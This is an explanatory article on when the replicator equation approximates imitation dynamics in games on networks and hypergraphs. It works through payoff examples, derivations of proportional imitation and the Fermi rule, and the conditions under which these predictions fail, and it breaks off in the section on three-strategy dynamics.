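# When replicator equations describe imitation on networks and in groups, and where their predictions fail

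## What are the replicator equation and imitation dynamics?

The replicator equation is a differential equation for the shares of competing strategies in a very large population. It comes from evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common, without players having to reason their way to a best choice. Biologists apply the equation to inherited behaviour. Researchers who study social behaviour usually use it as a simpler approximation to imitation dynamics, a random process, mostly run on a computer, in which individual players compare payoffs and sometimes copy one another. The approximation is very accurate for some copying rules and populations, but for others it gets even the surviving strategy wrong.

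### Two games

A payoff matrix of four numbers describes a game between two players with two strategies each. The rows are a player's own strategies, the columns are the other player's, and each entry is what the row player earns. In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector does neither.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
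|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

If b = 3 and c = 1, a defector earns 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while a cooperator earns 2 and −1 against the same opponents. Defecting therefore earns 1 more whatever the other player does, but two cooperators do better (2 each) than two defectors (0 each). Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

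Many social situations involve more than two people at once, and for these the usual model is the public goods game. Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, use the standard version. Each cooperator in a group of g members puts one token into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a synergy factor R and splits the result equally among all g members, including those who put in nothing. If the group contains n_C cooperators, the payoffs are

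defector: R × n_C / g

cooperator: R × n_C / g − 1

The ratio r = R/g, called the reduced synergy factor, is what a cooperator gets back from its own token. (*When groups attract* (2026) has the same payoffs but uses r for R.) In a group of three with R = 2.4, for example, r = 0.8. Suppose two members of this group have already chosen and the third is deciding what to do.

| Cooperators among the other two | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from cooperating |
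|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The gap is 0.2 in every row because a cooperator contributes 1 and gets back 0.8. In general the gap is 1 − r, so defection earns more when r is below 1 and cooperation earns more when r is above 1. In this example, three cooperators still earn 1.4 each while three defectors earn nothing, so the dilemma is the same as in the donation game.

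### The equation and its solutions

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, introduced the equation to give a moving picture of games that biologists had until then studied mainly through their stable states. Their argument takes a few lines. Let n_i be the number of players using strategy i, and suppose that this number grows exponentially at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff π_i. The whole population then grows at the average payoff, π̄ = Σ x_j π_j, where x_j is the share of strategy j. A share is a ratio of the two numbers, so its growth rate is the difference between their growth rates:

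dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − π̄)

In the replicator equation, which allows any number of strategies, a strategy's share of the population grows while it earns more than the average and shrinks while it earns less. Payoffs usually depend on these shares, so the growth rates change as the population changes. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, credit the name to Schuster and Sigmund (1983) and note that the same equation had appeared earlier in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks.

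Taylor and Jonker derived the replicator equation from reproduction, though they remarked that individuals might equally switch to whichever strategy is doing well. Deriving the equation from copying requires a separate argument.

With two strategies, A at share x and B at share 1 − x, the average payoff is xπ_A + (1 − x)π_B. Subtracting it from π_A leaves (1 − x)(π_A − π_B), and the equation becomes

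dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)

The direction of change depends only on the payoff gap. The factor x(1 − x) scales the speed of change, and is largest when x is one half and zero when either strategy is missing.

Payoffs here are averages over random encounters in a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In the donation game, a cooperator earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx, so the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is −c at every value of x. This difference is also constant in the public goods game. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues sum over every possible make-up of a group and find that it is r − 1, regardless of group size and how many cooperators there are.

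A constant gap G makes the equation solvable by hand. Starting from x = 1/2, the solution is the logistic curve

x(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Gt))

and from any other starting share x₀ the exponential carries an extra factor (1 − x₀)/x₀. With r = 0.8 the gap is −0.2, and cooperators fall from 50% to 12% at t = 10 and to under 2% at t = 20. With r = 1.2 the curve is the mirror image, and cooperators stand at 88% at t = 10. (Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues print this solution with the signs in the exponents swapped; their differential equation gives the version here.)

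One strategy dominates the other if it does better whatever share of the population uses each. Hofbauer and Sigmund list the few alternatives to dominance in a matrix game with two strategies.

The first is coexistence. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* works through a hawk-dove game, in which doves share food and hawks fight for it. A dove earns 2 against a dove and 1 against a hawk, while a hawk earns 3 against a dove and 0 against another hawk. If x is the share of doves, doves earn 1 − 2x more than hawks on average. This difference is positive when x is below 1/2 and negative when x is above it, so the population moves towards x = 1/2 from either side. After one unit of time, a share of doves that starts at 0.6 falls to about 0.56, and one that starts at 0.4 rises to about 0.44.

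Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, give a stag hunt in which a cooperator earns 6 with a cooperator and 1 with a defector, while a defector earns 5 and 2. If x is the share of cooperators, the payoff gap in their favour is 2x − 1, which is the hawk-dove gap multiplied by −1. The rest point is again at one half, but it is now unstable. A population that starts at 0.6 moves to full cooperation, and one that starts at 0.4 moves to full defection. The game is therefore bistable, meaning that both end states are stable and the starting share determines which one the population reaches.

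The last case is neutrality, where the payoff gap is exactly zero at every x, as in the public goods game at r = 1. Under the replicator equation, any starting share then persists forever.

Roca and colleagues describe all these cases with two parameters, S and T, by fixing the other two payoffs. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T. The gap is then S − (S + T − 1)x, with a rest point at x = S/(S + T − 1) if that value is between 0 and 1. Cooperators and defectors coexist when T is above 1 and S is above 0 (the snowdrift game, another name for hawk-dove). The dynamics are bistable when T is below 1 and S is below 0. Defectors always win in the prisoner's dilemma, where T is above 1 and S is below 0.

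### One step of imitation

An imitation simulation keeps a list of players, each with a strategy, and repeats one small step many times instead of solving an equation for x. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) describes this step for a well-mixed population. The program picks one player at random as the focal player and another as the model player, then compares their payoffs. Depending on the comparison, and usually on a random draw as well, the focal player either copies the model player's strategy or keeps its own. In a population of M players, M steps make one unit of time, so each player gets one chance to change per unit of time on average.

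The update rule fixes whom a player compares with and how likely the copying is. Two rules matter most.

Under proportional imitation, a focal player copies only a better-paid model, with probability

(model's payoff − focal player's payoff) / Δ

where Δ, the maximal payoff difference, keeps the result at or below 1. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the largest gap between players of different strategies is 3 − (−1) = 4, so Δ = 4. Suppose that each player's payoff comes from a single game with a random partner, as in Fontanari's model. A cooperator who earned 2 and looks at a defector who earned 3 switches with probability 1/4. A cooperator who met a defector and earned −1 switches for certain. Luck can also work the other way: a defector who met another defector and earned 0 copies a cooperator who earned 2 with probability 1/2. Defection gains only on balance, over many steps.

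The Fermi rule takes its name from a formula in physics. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) sets it out in two moves: draw two players at random, then let the first copy the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference))

where the difference is the second player's payoff minus the first's, and β is the strength of selection. With β = 1, a player copies someone who earns 1 more with probability 0.73, and someone who earns 1 less with probability 0.27. So mistakes happen under this rule, as they never do under proportional imitation. With β = 0.1 the two probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, and payoffs hardly count. Researchers call the limit of small β weak selection. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss and the strategies drift.

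Neither rule can bring back a strategy that has disappeared, since nobody is left to copy. A population in which everyone uses the same strategy therefore stays that way. Such a state is called absorbing, and the takeover that leads to it is called fixation. The replicator equation has a weaker version of this property. As *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) explains, a share of zero stays at zero under the equation, while a positive share remains positive at every finite time, however small it gets. Cooperators on a logistic curve therefore never quite die out, whereas in a simulation with a thousand players the last cooperator eventually switches. Some models avoid absorbing states by adding mutation. In *When groups attract*, for example, the focal player sometimes mutates instead of imitating.

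### Networks and groups

So far, everyone could meet everyone. Real people interact with a few others, and we can represent these interactions as a network in which each node is a player and a link joins two players who interact. A player's neighbours are the players linked to them, and a player's degree is their number of neighbours. A well-mixed population corresponds to the complete network, in which every pair of players is linked.

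Links join pairs of players, so they suit the donation game but not the public goods game. The right structure for groups is a hypergraph, which consists of a set of players and a set of groups. Each group is called a hyperedge (Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues call it a hyperlink), and its order g is the number of players in it. A player's hyperdegree k is the number of groups they belong to.

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues give a small example with seven players and four groups. Players 1 and 3 form a pair, as do players 4 and 7, so these two hyperedges have order 2. Players 2, 3 and 4 form a group of three, as do players 4, 5 and 6, so these two have order 3. Player 4 belongs to three groups and so has hyperdegree 3, player 3 has hyperdegree 2, and everyone else has hyperdegree 1. Replacing each group with links between all its members would turn the hypergraph into an ordinary network,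 on which player 4 has degree 5. That network no longer shows whether players 4, 5 and 6 met as a trio or as three separate pairs.

On networks and in groups, the imitation step is the same except that the model player comes from the focal player's neighbours or from one of its groups. Players in several groups play several games. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (2025) adds up their payoffs from these games, while Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues take the average, as does *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026). When payoffs are added up, well-connected players can gain or lose more.

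The seven players play the public goods game with r = 0.8 in every group. Players 4, 5, 6 and 7 cooperate, players 1, 2 and 3 defect, and each player's payoff is its average over the groups it belongs to. Players 5 and 6 earn 1.4 each, players 4 and 7 earn 0.6 each, player 2 earns 0.8, player 3 earns 0.4 and player 1 earns 0. On average, cooperators earn 1.0 and defectors earn 0.4.

In a well-mixed population with the same r, cooperators would earn 0.2 less than defectors whatever their share of the population, so the replicator equation predicts that their share would fall. Here they earn 0.6 more because they are mostly grouped with each other, but this does not guarantee that cooperation will spread. Players 5 and 6 earn the most, but they share no group with a defector, so no defector can copy them. Cooperators and defectors are together only in the group of players 2, 3 and 4, where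 player 3 might copy player 4 and start to cooperate, or player 4 might copy player 2 and start to defect.

None of this detail appears in x. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, write that the early theory followed population averages, while the rules of behaviour act on single agents, who may have ties only to particular others. They add that individual fluctuations usually average out in large populations. The review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) notes that researchers often simulate every player on a network because the structure is too complicated for much analysis by hand. An equation that could replace those simulations would save much work. But the replicator equation contains only the global shares of the strategies, while a simulated player meets and copies only its neighbours, so we need to know under what conditions the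 two still give the same answer.

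## How does copying the better-paid lead to the replicator equation?

Fontanari derives the equation by calculating how likely a single player is to use strategy A after one step of imitation. The population is well mixed, the update rule is proportional imitation, and each player's payoff comes from one game with a random opponent.

### One player, one step

Let u be any payoff an A player can have, and v any payoff a B player can have. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where A is cooperation, u is 2 or −1 and v is 3 or 0. At a given moment, n_u of the M players use A and have payoff u, and m_v use B and have payoff v. The player we are following uses A and has payoff u with probability P(u), and uses B and has payoff v with probability Q(v). Summing P(u) over all u gives P, the probability that this player uses A.

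This player can move from B to A in only one way. The program must pick them as the focal player, which has probability 1/M, and pick a better-paid A player as the model, and then the copying must succeed. The move from A to B works the same way in reverse. Summing over all combinations of payoffs gives

gain = (1/M) Σ Q(v) × n_u/(M − 1) × [u − v]₊/Δ

loss = (1/M) Σ P(u) × m_v/(M − 1) × [v − u]₊/Δ

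where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The brackets express the rule that nobody copies a worse-paid player. In every other case the player's strategy stays the same, including when the model already uses it, so P changes by the gain minus the loss.

The replicator equation contains plain payoff differences and no brackets. To remove the brackets, note that

[v − u]₊ = (v − u) + [u − v]₊

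For v = 3 and u = 2 this reads 1 = 1 + 0, and for v = 0 and u = 2 it reads 0 = −2 + 2. The loss therefore splits into a part with plain differences and a one-sided remainder,

(1/M) Σ P(u) × m_v/(M − 1) × [u − v]₊/Δ

The remainder matches the gain except that it contains P(u) × m_v where the gain contains Q(v) × n_u. Two assumptions make these products equal. Players do not differ beforehand, so P(u) and Q(v) are the same for everyone. In an infinite population, the law of large numbers then makes the share of players in any condition equal to the probability of that condition, so that n_u/M = P(u) and m_v/M = Q(v). Both products become M × P(u) × Q(v), and the gain cancels the remainder. Only the plain differences are left:

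change in P per step = (1/M) × (1/Δ) Σ P(u) Q(v) (u − v)

One step lasts 1/M of a unit of time, and dividing by this length removes the factor 1/M. The copying probability is linear in the payoff difference, so the sum also splits into a part with u and a part with v. The sum of P(u) × u is P times π_A, the average payoff of A players, and the sum of Q(v) × v is (1 − P) times π_B. The result is

dP/dt = (1/Δ) P(1 − P)(π_A − π_B)

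In an infinite population, P equals the share x, so this is the replicator equation for two strategies, slowed by the factor Δ. Fontanari points out that the last step would not work with a nonlinear rule such as the Fermi rule.

So far, π_A is the average payoff of A players at that moment, and we have not yet assumed that opponents are random. If they are, π_A is a function of x alone (3x − 1 for cooperators in the donation game). Without such a function, we could not use the equation to predict anything from x.

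The calculation can also start from the expected change in the number of A players in the whole population in one step, which is Σ n_u m_v (u − v) / (M(M − 1)Δ). This is exact at any population size, because in each pair of an A player and a B player, both are equally likely to be the focal player. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) starts from the expected change for a game between citizens who may commit crimes and inspectors who may catch them. A large population is still necessary, because in a small one the actual change can be far from the expected change.

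### A worked example

Suppose half of a large population cooperates in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, so that Δ = 4. If a cooperator and a defector get their payoffs from separate games, there are four possible combinations of payoffs, all equally likely.

| Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Who may copy the other | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Cooperator | 1/4 |
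| 2 | 0 | Defector | 1/2 |
| −1 | 3 | Cooperator | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | Cooperator | 1/4 |

In a quarter of all steps, the focal player is a cooperator and the model is a defector. The cooperator then switches with an average probability of (1/4 + 0 + 1 + 1/4)/4 = 0.375, so 9.4% of all steps turn a cooperator into a defector. In another quarter, the roles are reversed and the defector switches with an average probability of 0.125, so 3.1% of all steps turn a defector into a cooperator. Subtracting the first share from the second gives −6.25%, which matches the formula: (1/4) × (1/2) × (1/2) × (−1) = −0.0625.

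The derivation holds for any number of players in a game. With more players, u and v can take more values, and the sums cover more combinations. In the public goods game with three players and R = 2.4, each strategy has three possible payoffs, so there are nine combinations instead of four, and Δ is 1.6 − (−0.2) = 1.8. The average gap is still −0.2, so cooperators who start at 50% fall to 12% as before, but at t = 18 instead of t = 10. Fontanari adds that the proof extends easily to more than two strategies.

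### Earlier results on proportional imitation

Fontanari's contribution is a simpler proof for a common kind of simulation. The link between imitation and the replicator equation is older. Helbing, in *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, dates the proportional imitation rule to 1992 and derives the equation by subtracting the flow of players out of a strategy from the flow into it. Helbing's players compare average payoffs, but the central step is the same identity, [u − v]₊ − [v − u]₊ = u − v. Helbing also notes that players need not restrict themselves to better-paid models. The equation follows from any copying rate of the form

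constant + λ × (model's payoff) − (1 − λ) × (focal player's payoff)

up to an overall factor, provided that the rate never becomes negative. Subtracting the rate in one direction from the rate in the other always leaves the plain payoff difference.

The economist Karl Schlag came to the rule by asking how a player ought to imitate. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1994) considers players who meet a random opponent, receive one payoff and then observe one other player, which is already close to Fontanari's setting. In a later version, Schlag (1996) looks for rules that never lower a player's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the possible actions pay. Such rules must meet two conditions. Players may change strategy only by copying, and the probability that one player copies another, minus the probability of copying in the opposite direction, must be proportional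 to the difference between their payoffs. The proof relies on the fact that a player sees single payoffs but wants to improve an average, and only a linear function always gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging. Copying every better-paid player with certainty fails the test because a strategy that usually pays slightly more can have the lower average.

Of the rules that pass, proportional imitation with Δ equal to the full range of payoffs gives the largest expected improvement without ever copying a worse-paid player. So linearity has a justification besides convenient algebra, although that does not mean real people imitate this way.

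### Average payoffs and the noise term

Before Fontanari's paper, the standard reference for this link was Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*. In their model, every player meets a representative sample of the population, so all players with the same strategy have the same payoff. A focal player copies the model with probability

1/2 + (w/2) × (model's payoff − focal player's payoff)/Δ

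where w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. With equal payoffs the decision is a coin toss, and a player copies a worse-paid model less than half the time but still often. In Helbing's family of rules, this is the case λ = 1/2.

Let T⁺ be the probability that the number of A players rises by one in a step, and T⁻ the probability that it falls by one. Traulsen and colleagues write down how the probability of each possible number of A players changes from step to step, and expand the result for large M. Two terms survive, and together they give

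dx/dt = (T⁺ − T⁻) + √((T⁺ + T⁻)/M) × ξ

where ξ is random noise with mean zero. The first term is called the drift, meaning here the average direction of change (biologists use "drift" for random change). For this copying rule it is w x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)/Δ. The second term is the noise, and it depends on the sum of the two probabilities because switches in both directions add randomness even when they cancel on average. As M grows, the noise shrinks like 1/√M and the replicator equation is what remains.

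Copying rules with the same drift can differ in noise. The table compares three rules in the donation game with half the population cooperating, Δ = 4 and w = 1. The last column gives the typical random change in x over one unit of time when M = 100.

| Payoffs and copying rule | Steps towards cooperation | Steps towards defection | Difference | Random change in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game, copy only the better-paid | 3.1% | 9.4% | −6.25% | 0.035 |
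| Average, copy only the better-paid | 0% | 6.25% | −6.25% | 0.025 |
| Average, may copy the worse-paid | 9.4% | 15.6% | −6.25% | 0.05 |

All three rules lead to the same replicator equation, under which cooperation initially falls by 0.0625 per unit of time. Under the third rule, the random changes are almost as large as this with 100 players, and ten times smaller with 10,000.

Traulsen and colleagues checked the expansion against simulations of a donation game, averaged over a million runs. The mean's deviation from the replicator equation and the variance between runs both shrank in proportion to 1/M.

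### The Moran process and the adjusted equation

Traulsen and colleagues apply the same expansion to the Moran process, a standard biological model of reproduction. In each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, here 1 − w + wπ, and its offspring replaces a random individual. Szabó and Fáth note that this is formally a kind of imitation, because one member of a population of constant size gives up its strategy for another's. But it requires global information, because an individual's chance of reproducing depends on its fitness relative to the population average.

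That comparison puts the average payoff into the denominator. The limit is the adjusted replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(π_A − π̄)/(Γ + π̄)

with Γ = (1 − w)/w. As *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) explains, evolution under this equation is fast when the population does poorly on average and slow when it does well. In the donation game that Traulsen and colleagues simulated (b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9, with c added to every payoff to avoid negative values), defectors who start at 10% reach 50% at about t = 7.3 under the standard equation and t = 4.3 under the adjusted one.

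In a single population with two strategies, the adjustment changes only the speed, so the rest points and the direction of change stay the same. With two interacting populations it can change the outcome, because each population has its own average payoff and therefore its own speed. Traulsen and colleagues show this with a game in which males are faithful or philandering, females are coy or fast, and the best strategy for each sex depends on what the other does. Under the standard equation, the shares cycle forever around a state in which half of each population uses each strategy. Under the adjusted equation, they spiral into that state. Switching from pairwise copying to the Moran process may therefore change the prediction even with infinite populations.

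### When single-game and average payoffs differ

The choice between single-game and average payoffs affects the noise, and in some situations that noise is the only thing that makes the population move. The choice can therefore matter more than the table of three rules might suggest. Fontanari's example is the majority-vote game, which *N-player game formulation of the majority-vote model of opinion dynamics* (Soares and Fontanari, 2024) uses as a model of how opinions spread. Each player holds opinion A or B. To receive a payoff, a player joins a random group and earns 1 if their opinion is in the majority there and 0 if it is in the minority. In a tie, the player earns 1 with probability 1/2.

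With groups of four and opinions split evenly, holders of A and of B both earn 0.69 on average. Players who compared these averages and copied only the better-paid would never copy anyone, and the population would stay at one half. If players instead compare payoffs from single games, some have just won and others have just lost, so about 5% of steps turn an A into a B and another 5% turn a B into an A. These switches balance on average, but in a finite population chance soon moves x away from one half. This rest point is unstable, so the majority then tends to grow until one opinion takes over.

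Soares and Fontanari's payoff formulas show that the two opinions earn equal average payoffs in this game only when the population is evenly split. Fontanari describes the averages as identical without this condition, so that comparing them would freeze the population in its initial state. But if 52% hold opinion A, they earn 0.71 on average and the others 0.66, so players who compared averages would move towards A. The freeze also depends on one-sided copying, because under the rule of Traulsen and colleagues, players with equal payoffs still copy each other half the time.

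Soares and Fontanari also ran simulations with single-game payoffs and groups of four, starting from 52%. With 10,000 players, individual runs differed noticeably from the replicator equation, but with 100,000 they matched it perfectly.

Researchers often use payoffs from one or a few games because simulations then need much less computation. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), each player chooses one random partner for a repeated game, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the population. This allowed populations of up to 100,000, compared with at most 200 in an earlier study where everyone played everyone. Nowak found that adding partners did not change the results, even though the simulations used the Fermi update rule, for which Fontanari's proof does not hold.

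That does not always hold. *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) treats the randomness of payoffs as a higher "temperature", so payoffs have less influence on who copies whom. Roca and colleagues simulate an even more sensitive case, in which players divide sums of money and, after every s games, a copy of the richest player replaces the poorest. This rule amplifies luck, and the players' behaviour fluctuates much more when s is small.

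### How much does the derivation prove?

Fontanari calls the proof "elementary (and admittedly non-rigorous)". Its weak point is its use of the law of large numbers. In its simplest form, this law applies to independent events, but copying makes players' strategies depend on one another. That shares continue to match probabilities over time is assumed without proof.

Schlag (1996) proves a result of this kind for a simpler setting, in which all players revise their strategies in each round and a strategy's payoffs do not depend on what others do. For any fixed number of rounds and any margin of error, a large enough population stays within that margin of the predicted shares with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Under proportional imitation, the prediction is a discrete-time version of the replicator equation. The number of rounds must be fixed before the population is made large,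 a condition that *When Less is More* (2025) also attaches to the limit, so the theorem does not cover the long-run behavior of a population of fixed size.

The length of the time step is a separate assumption. In Fontanari's scheme one player revises at a time, so the step of 1/M shrinks as the population grows. If a large part of the population revises at once, the step stays large even when M is infinite. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, study this case in congestion games with two strategies, where a strategy's payoff falls as more players use it. The replicator equation always leads to equilibrium in these games, but proportional imitation with large steps can move away from the equilibrium or become chaotic, depending on where the equilibrium lies. This happens because too many players respond to the same payoffs and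 overshoot.

### Assumptions that a network can violate

In a large well-mixed population, the focal and model players have almost certainly not just played each other, but on a network they are neighbours and usually have. When a cooperator and a defector play a donation game, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3, the widest gap possible, and these payoffs then enter their comparison. Miękisz and Hauert (2018) report in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* that interactions with competitors always inhibit cooperation in social dilemmas. The table includes the assumption that the two players have not just played each other.

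| Assumption | Where it enters the derivation | How a network can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents are a random sample of the population | π_A and π_B depend only on x | Players meet the same few neighbours, so cooperators may meet each other more often than x implies |
| Anyone can be the model player | The factors n_u/(M − 1) and m_v/(M − 1) | Players copy only neighbours, so high earners surrounded by their own strategy convert nobody |
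| The focal and model players have not just played each other | Their payoffs come from separate games | Neighbours both play and copy each other |
| Players do not differ beforehand | P(u) and Q(v) are the same for everyone | Players with many links can earn more, and more players can copy them |
| Shares equal probabilities | n_u/M = P(u) and m_v/M = Q(v) | Copying creates clusters of neighbours with the same strategy, however large the population |
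| Copying is linear in the payoff difference | The sum splits into π_A and π_B | Payoffs added up over many links can differ by more than a Δ chosen for typical players, and the probability cannot rise above 1 |
| Few players revise at once | The time step is 1/M | If everyone revises together, whole neighbourhoods can switch in response to the same payoffs |

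## How do the copying rule and the maximal payoff difference change the prediction?

Proportional imitation leads to the replicator equation with a factor 1/Δ in front. If Δ is the same constant for every pair of players, it affects only the speed of change. Doubling Δ halves every copying probability, so the population passes through the same strategy fractions in the same order but takes twice as long. If players revise one at a time, the same holds for the random changes in a finite population, because doubling Δ doubles the typical wait before each successful copy and changes nothing else. A Δ that varies between pairs of players can change more than the speed, and so can a copying probability that is not linear in the payoff difference.

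### Δ in the public goods game

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues find Δ by comparing extremes. In a group of g players with reduced synergy factor r, a defector earns the most, r(g − 1), when everyone else cooperates, and the least, 0, when nobody does. A cooperator earns the most, gr − 1, when everyone else cooperates too, and the least, r − 1, when nobody else does. Copying someone with the same strategy changes nothing, so only two gaps matter:

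best-paid defector − worst-paid cooperator = r(g − 1) − (r − 1) = r(g − 2) + 1

best-paid cooperator − worst-paid defector = gr − 1

Δ is the larger of the two gaps. This is the first gap, r(g − 2) + 1, when r < 1 and the second, gr − 1, when r > 1. The same values work for players who average their payoffs over several groups, since an average cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged.

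Dividing the average payoff gap by Δ gives the speed of the process,

Q = (π_D − π_C)/Δ = (1 − r)/Δ

and the replicator equation becomes dx_D/dt = Q x_D x_C. If the population starts evenly split, the share of the losing strategy after time t is 1/(1 + e^(|Q|t)). This share never reaches zero, so Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues ask when it falls to 1/N, which is a single player in a population of N. Setting the two expressions equal gives e^(|Q|T) = N − 1, and therefore a relaxation time of

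T = ln(N − 1)/|Q|

For N = 1,000 the logarithm is 6.9. The table shows T for groups of three. A time step here is a full unit of time rather than a single revision.

| r | Δ | \|Q\| | T (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.111 | 62 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.00503 | 1,370 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 0.0005 | 13,800 |
| 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.077 | 90 |

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues stopped their simulations after 10,000 time steps. For groups of three, this is too early for the equation to get close to its final state when r is between about 0.9986 and 1.0014. At that point the equation still gives 0.7% cooperators at r = 0.999 and 38% at r = 0.9999. It eventually leads to full defection in both cases, but someone who looked only at the fractions at the end of the run could mistake them for stable coexistence. Because the range is narrow, early stopping doesn't explain cooperators surviving at, say,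 r = 0.9, unless the process is much slower than the formula implies.

Population size matters much less. With a million players instead of a thousand, T only doubles, because the formula contains the logarithm of N.

The formula also gives longer relaxation times for larger groups. At r = 0.8, T is 35 time steps for pairs, 62 for groups of three and 117 for groups of five. The average payoff gap is 0.2 in all three cases, so the slowdown comes entirely from Δ and would disappear if the modeller used the Δ for groups of five throughout. The difference between r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 in the table also comes from Δ, which is larger at r = 1.2, where cooperators have the same advantage as defectors have at r = 0.8. Relaxation times from simulations with different values of Δ are therefore hard to compare unless we first rescale them to a common Δ.

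### When Δ is too large or differs between pairs

When players on a network add up their payoffs over all their links, the largest possible payoff difference between two players depends on how many links the better-connected one has. Roca and colleagues set Δ to the larger of the two players' degrees multiplied by the range of payoffs in a single game. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 this range is 4, so Δ is 16 for two players with 4 links each, and 400 for a pair that includes a hub (a player with far more links than most) with 100 links.

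A simulation that sets Δ to 400 for everyone keeps all probabilities at or below 1, but players with 4 links then copy each other 25 times more slowly than necessary. This does not change where the population is heading, but it can change how far the population gets before the simulation stops. In the public goods game above, 10,000 time steps are too few in the range 0.9986–1.0014, and a Δ 25 times too large would widen that range to about 0.966–1.036. If everyone revises at once, Δ also affects how many players switch together, and a larger value can prevent the overshooting that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied.

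Roca and colleagues avoid the slowdown by choosing Δ separately for each pair. When all players have the same degree k, this is harmless, because dividing a summed payoff difference by k times the payoff range is the same as dividing the difference in average payoffs by the range. When degrees differ, Δ can vary from pair to pair. The expected change in cooperation is a sum over pairs of a cooperator and a defector, and each pair's term is now weighted by its own 1/Δ.

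These weights can reverse the direction of change. Suppose half of the comparisons between a cooperator and a defector involve two players with 4 links each, and in these the defector earns 2 more. The other half involve a hub, and in these the cooperator earns 20 more. With Δ = 400 for everyone, the average push towards cooperation is proportional to (−2 + 20)/400, which is positive, so cooperation rises. With Δ = 16 for the first half and 400 for the second, it is proportional to −2/16 + 20/400 = −0.075, so cooperation falls. Cooperation can therefore rise in one simulation and fall in another, even if both use "proportional imitation" on the same network with the same payoffs.

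### Nonlinear rules with average payoffs

Let p(z) be the probability that a focal player copies a model who earns z more. If the population is well mixed and everyone with the same strategy has the same average payoff, let G = π_A − π_B. Players move from B to A at the rate x(1 − x)p(G) and from A to B at the rate x(1 − x)p(−G). The population equation is the difference between these flows:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[p(G) − p(−G)]

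Under proportional imitation the bracket is G/Δ. For the Fermi rule it is

1/(1 + e^(−βG)) − 1/(1 + e^(βG)) = (e^(βG) − 1)/(e^(βG) + 1) = tanh(βG/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that is close to its argument near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. This gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_A − π_B)/2)

Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, derive the same equation, with an extra constant because only some of the updates in their model concern strategies. The rule also has a biological interpretation. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* points out that if fitness is e^(β × payoff), the copying probability is the role model's fitness divided by the sum of both players' fitnesses.

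The Fermi equation has the same rest points and direction of change as the replicator equation and differs only in speed, because tanh(βG/2) is zero only when G is zero and otherwise has the same sign as G. For small β, tanh(βG/2) is close to βG/2, so the Fermi equation is approximately the replicator equation with Δ replaced by 2/β. For large β, the speed approaches a limit because the probability of copying cannot exceed 1.

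In the public goods game G is constant, so the solution is still a logistic curve. At r = 0.8 and N = 1,000, the relaxation time is 69 time steps with β = 1 and 9 with β = 10, and it cannot fall below 6.9 however large β is. When the payoff gap varies with x, strong selection shortens the time spent where the gap is small much more than the time spent where it is large, so rescaling time by a constant factor cannot turn the weak-selection curve into the strong-selection curve.

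Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies Δ by ten, so proportional imitation stays the same. Under the Fermi rule, this rescaling has the same effect as making β ten times larger.

With two strategies, then, the Fermi rule is fairly harmless as long as players compare average payoffs. With three or more it can change the direction too, because a strategy's growth now depends on a sum of separate tanh terms:

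dx_i/dt = x_i Σ x_j tanh(β(π_i − π_j)/2)

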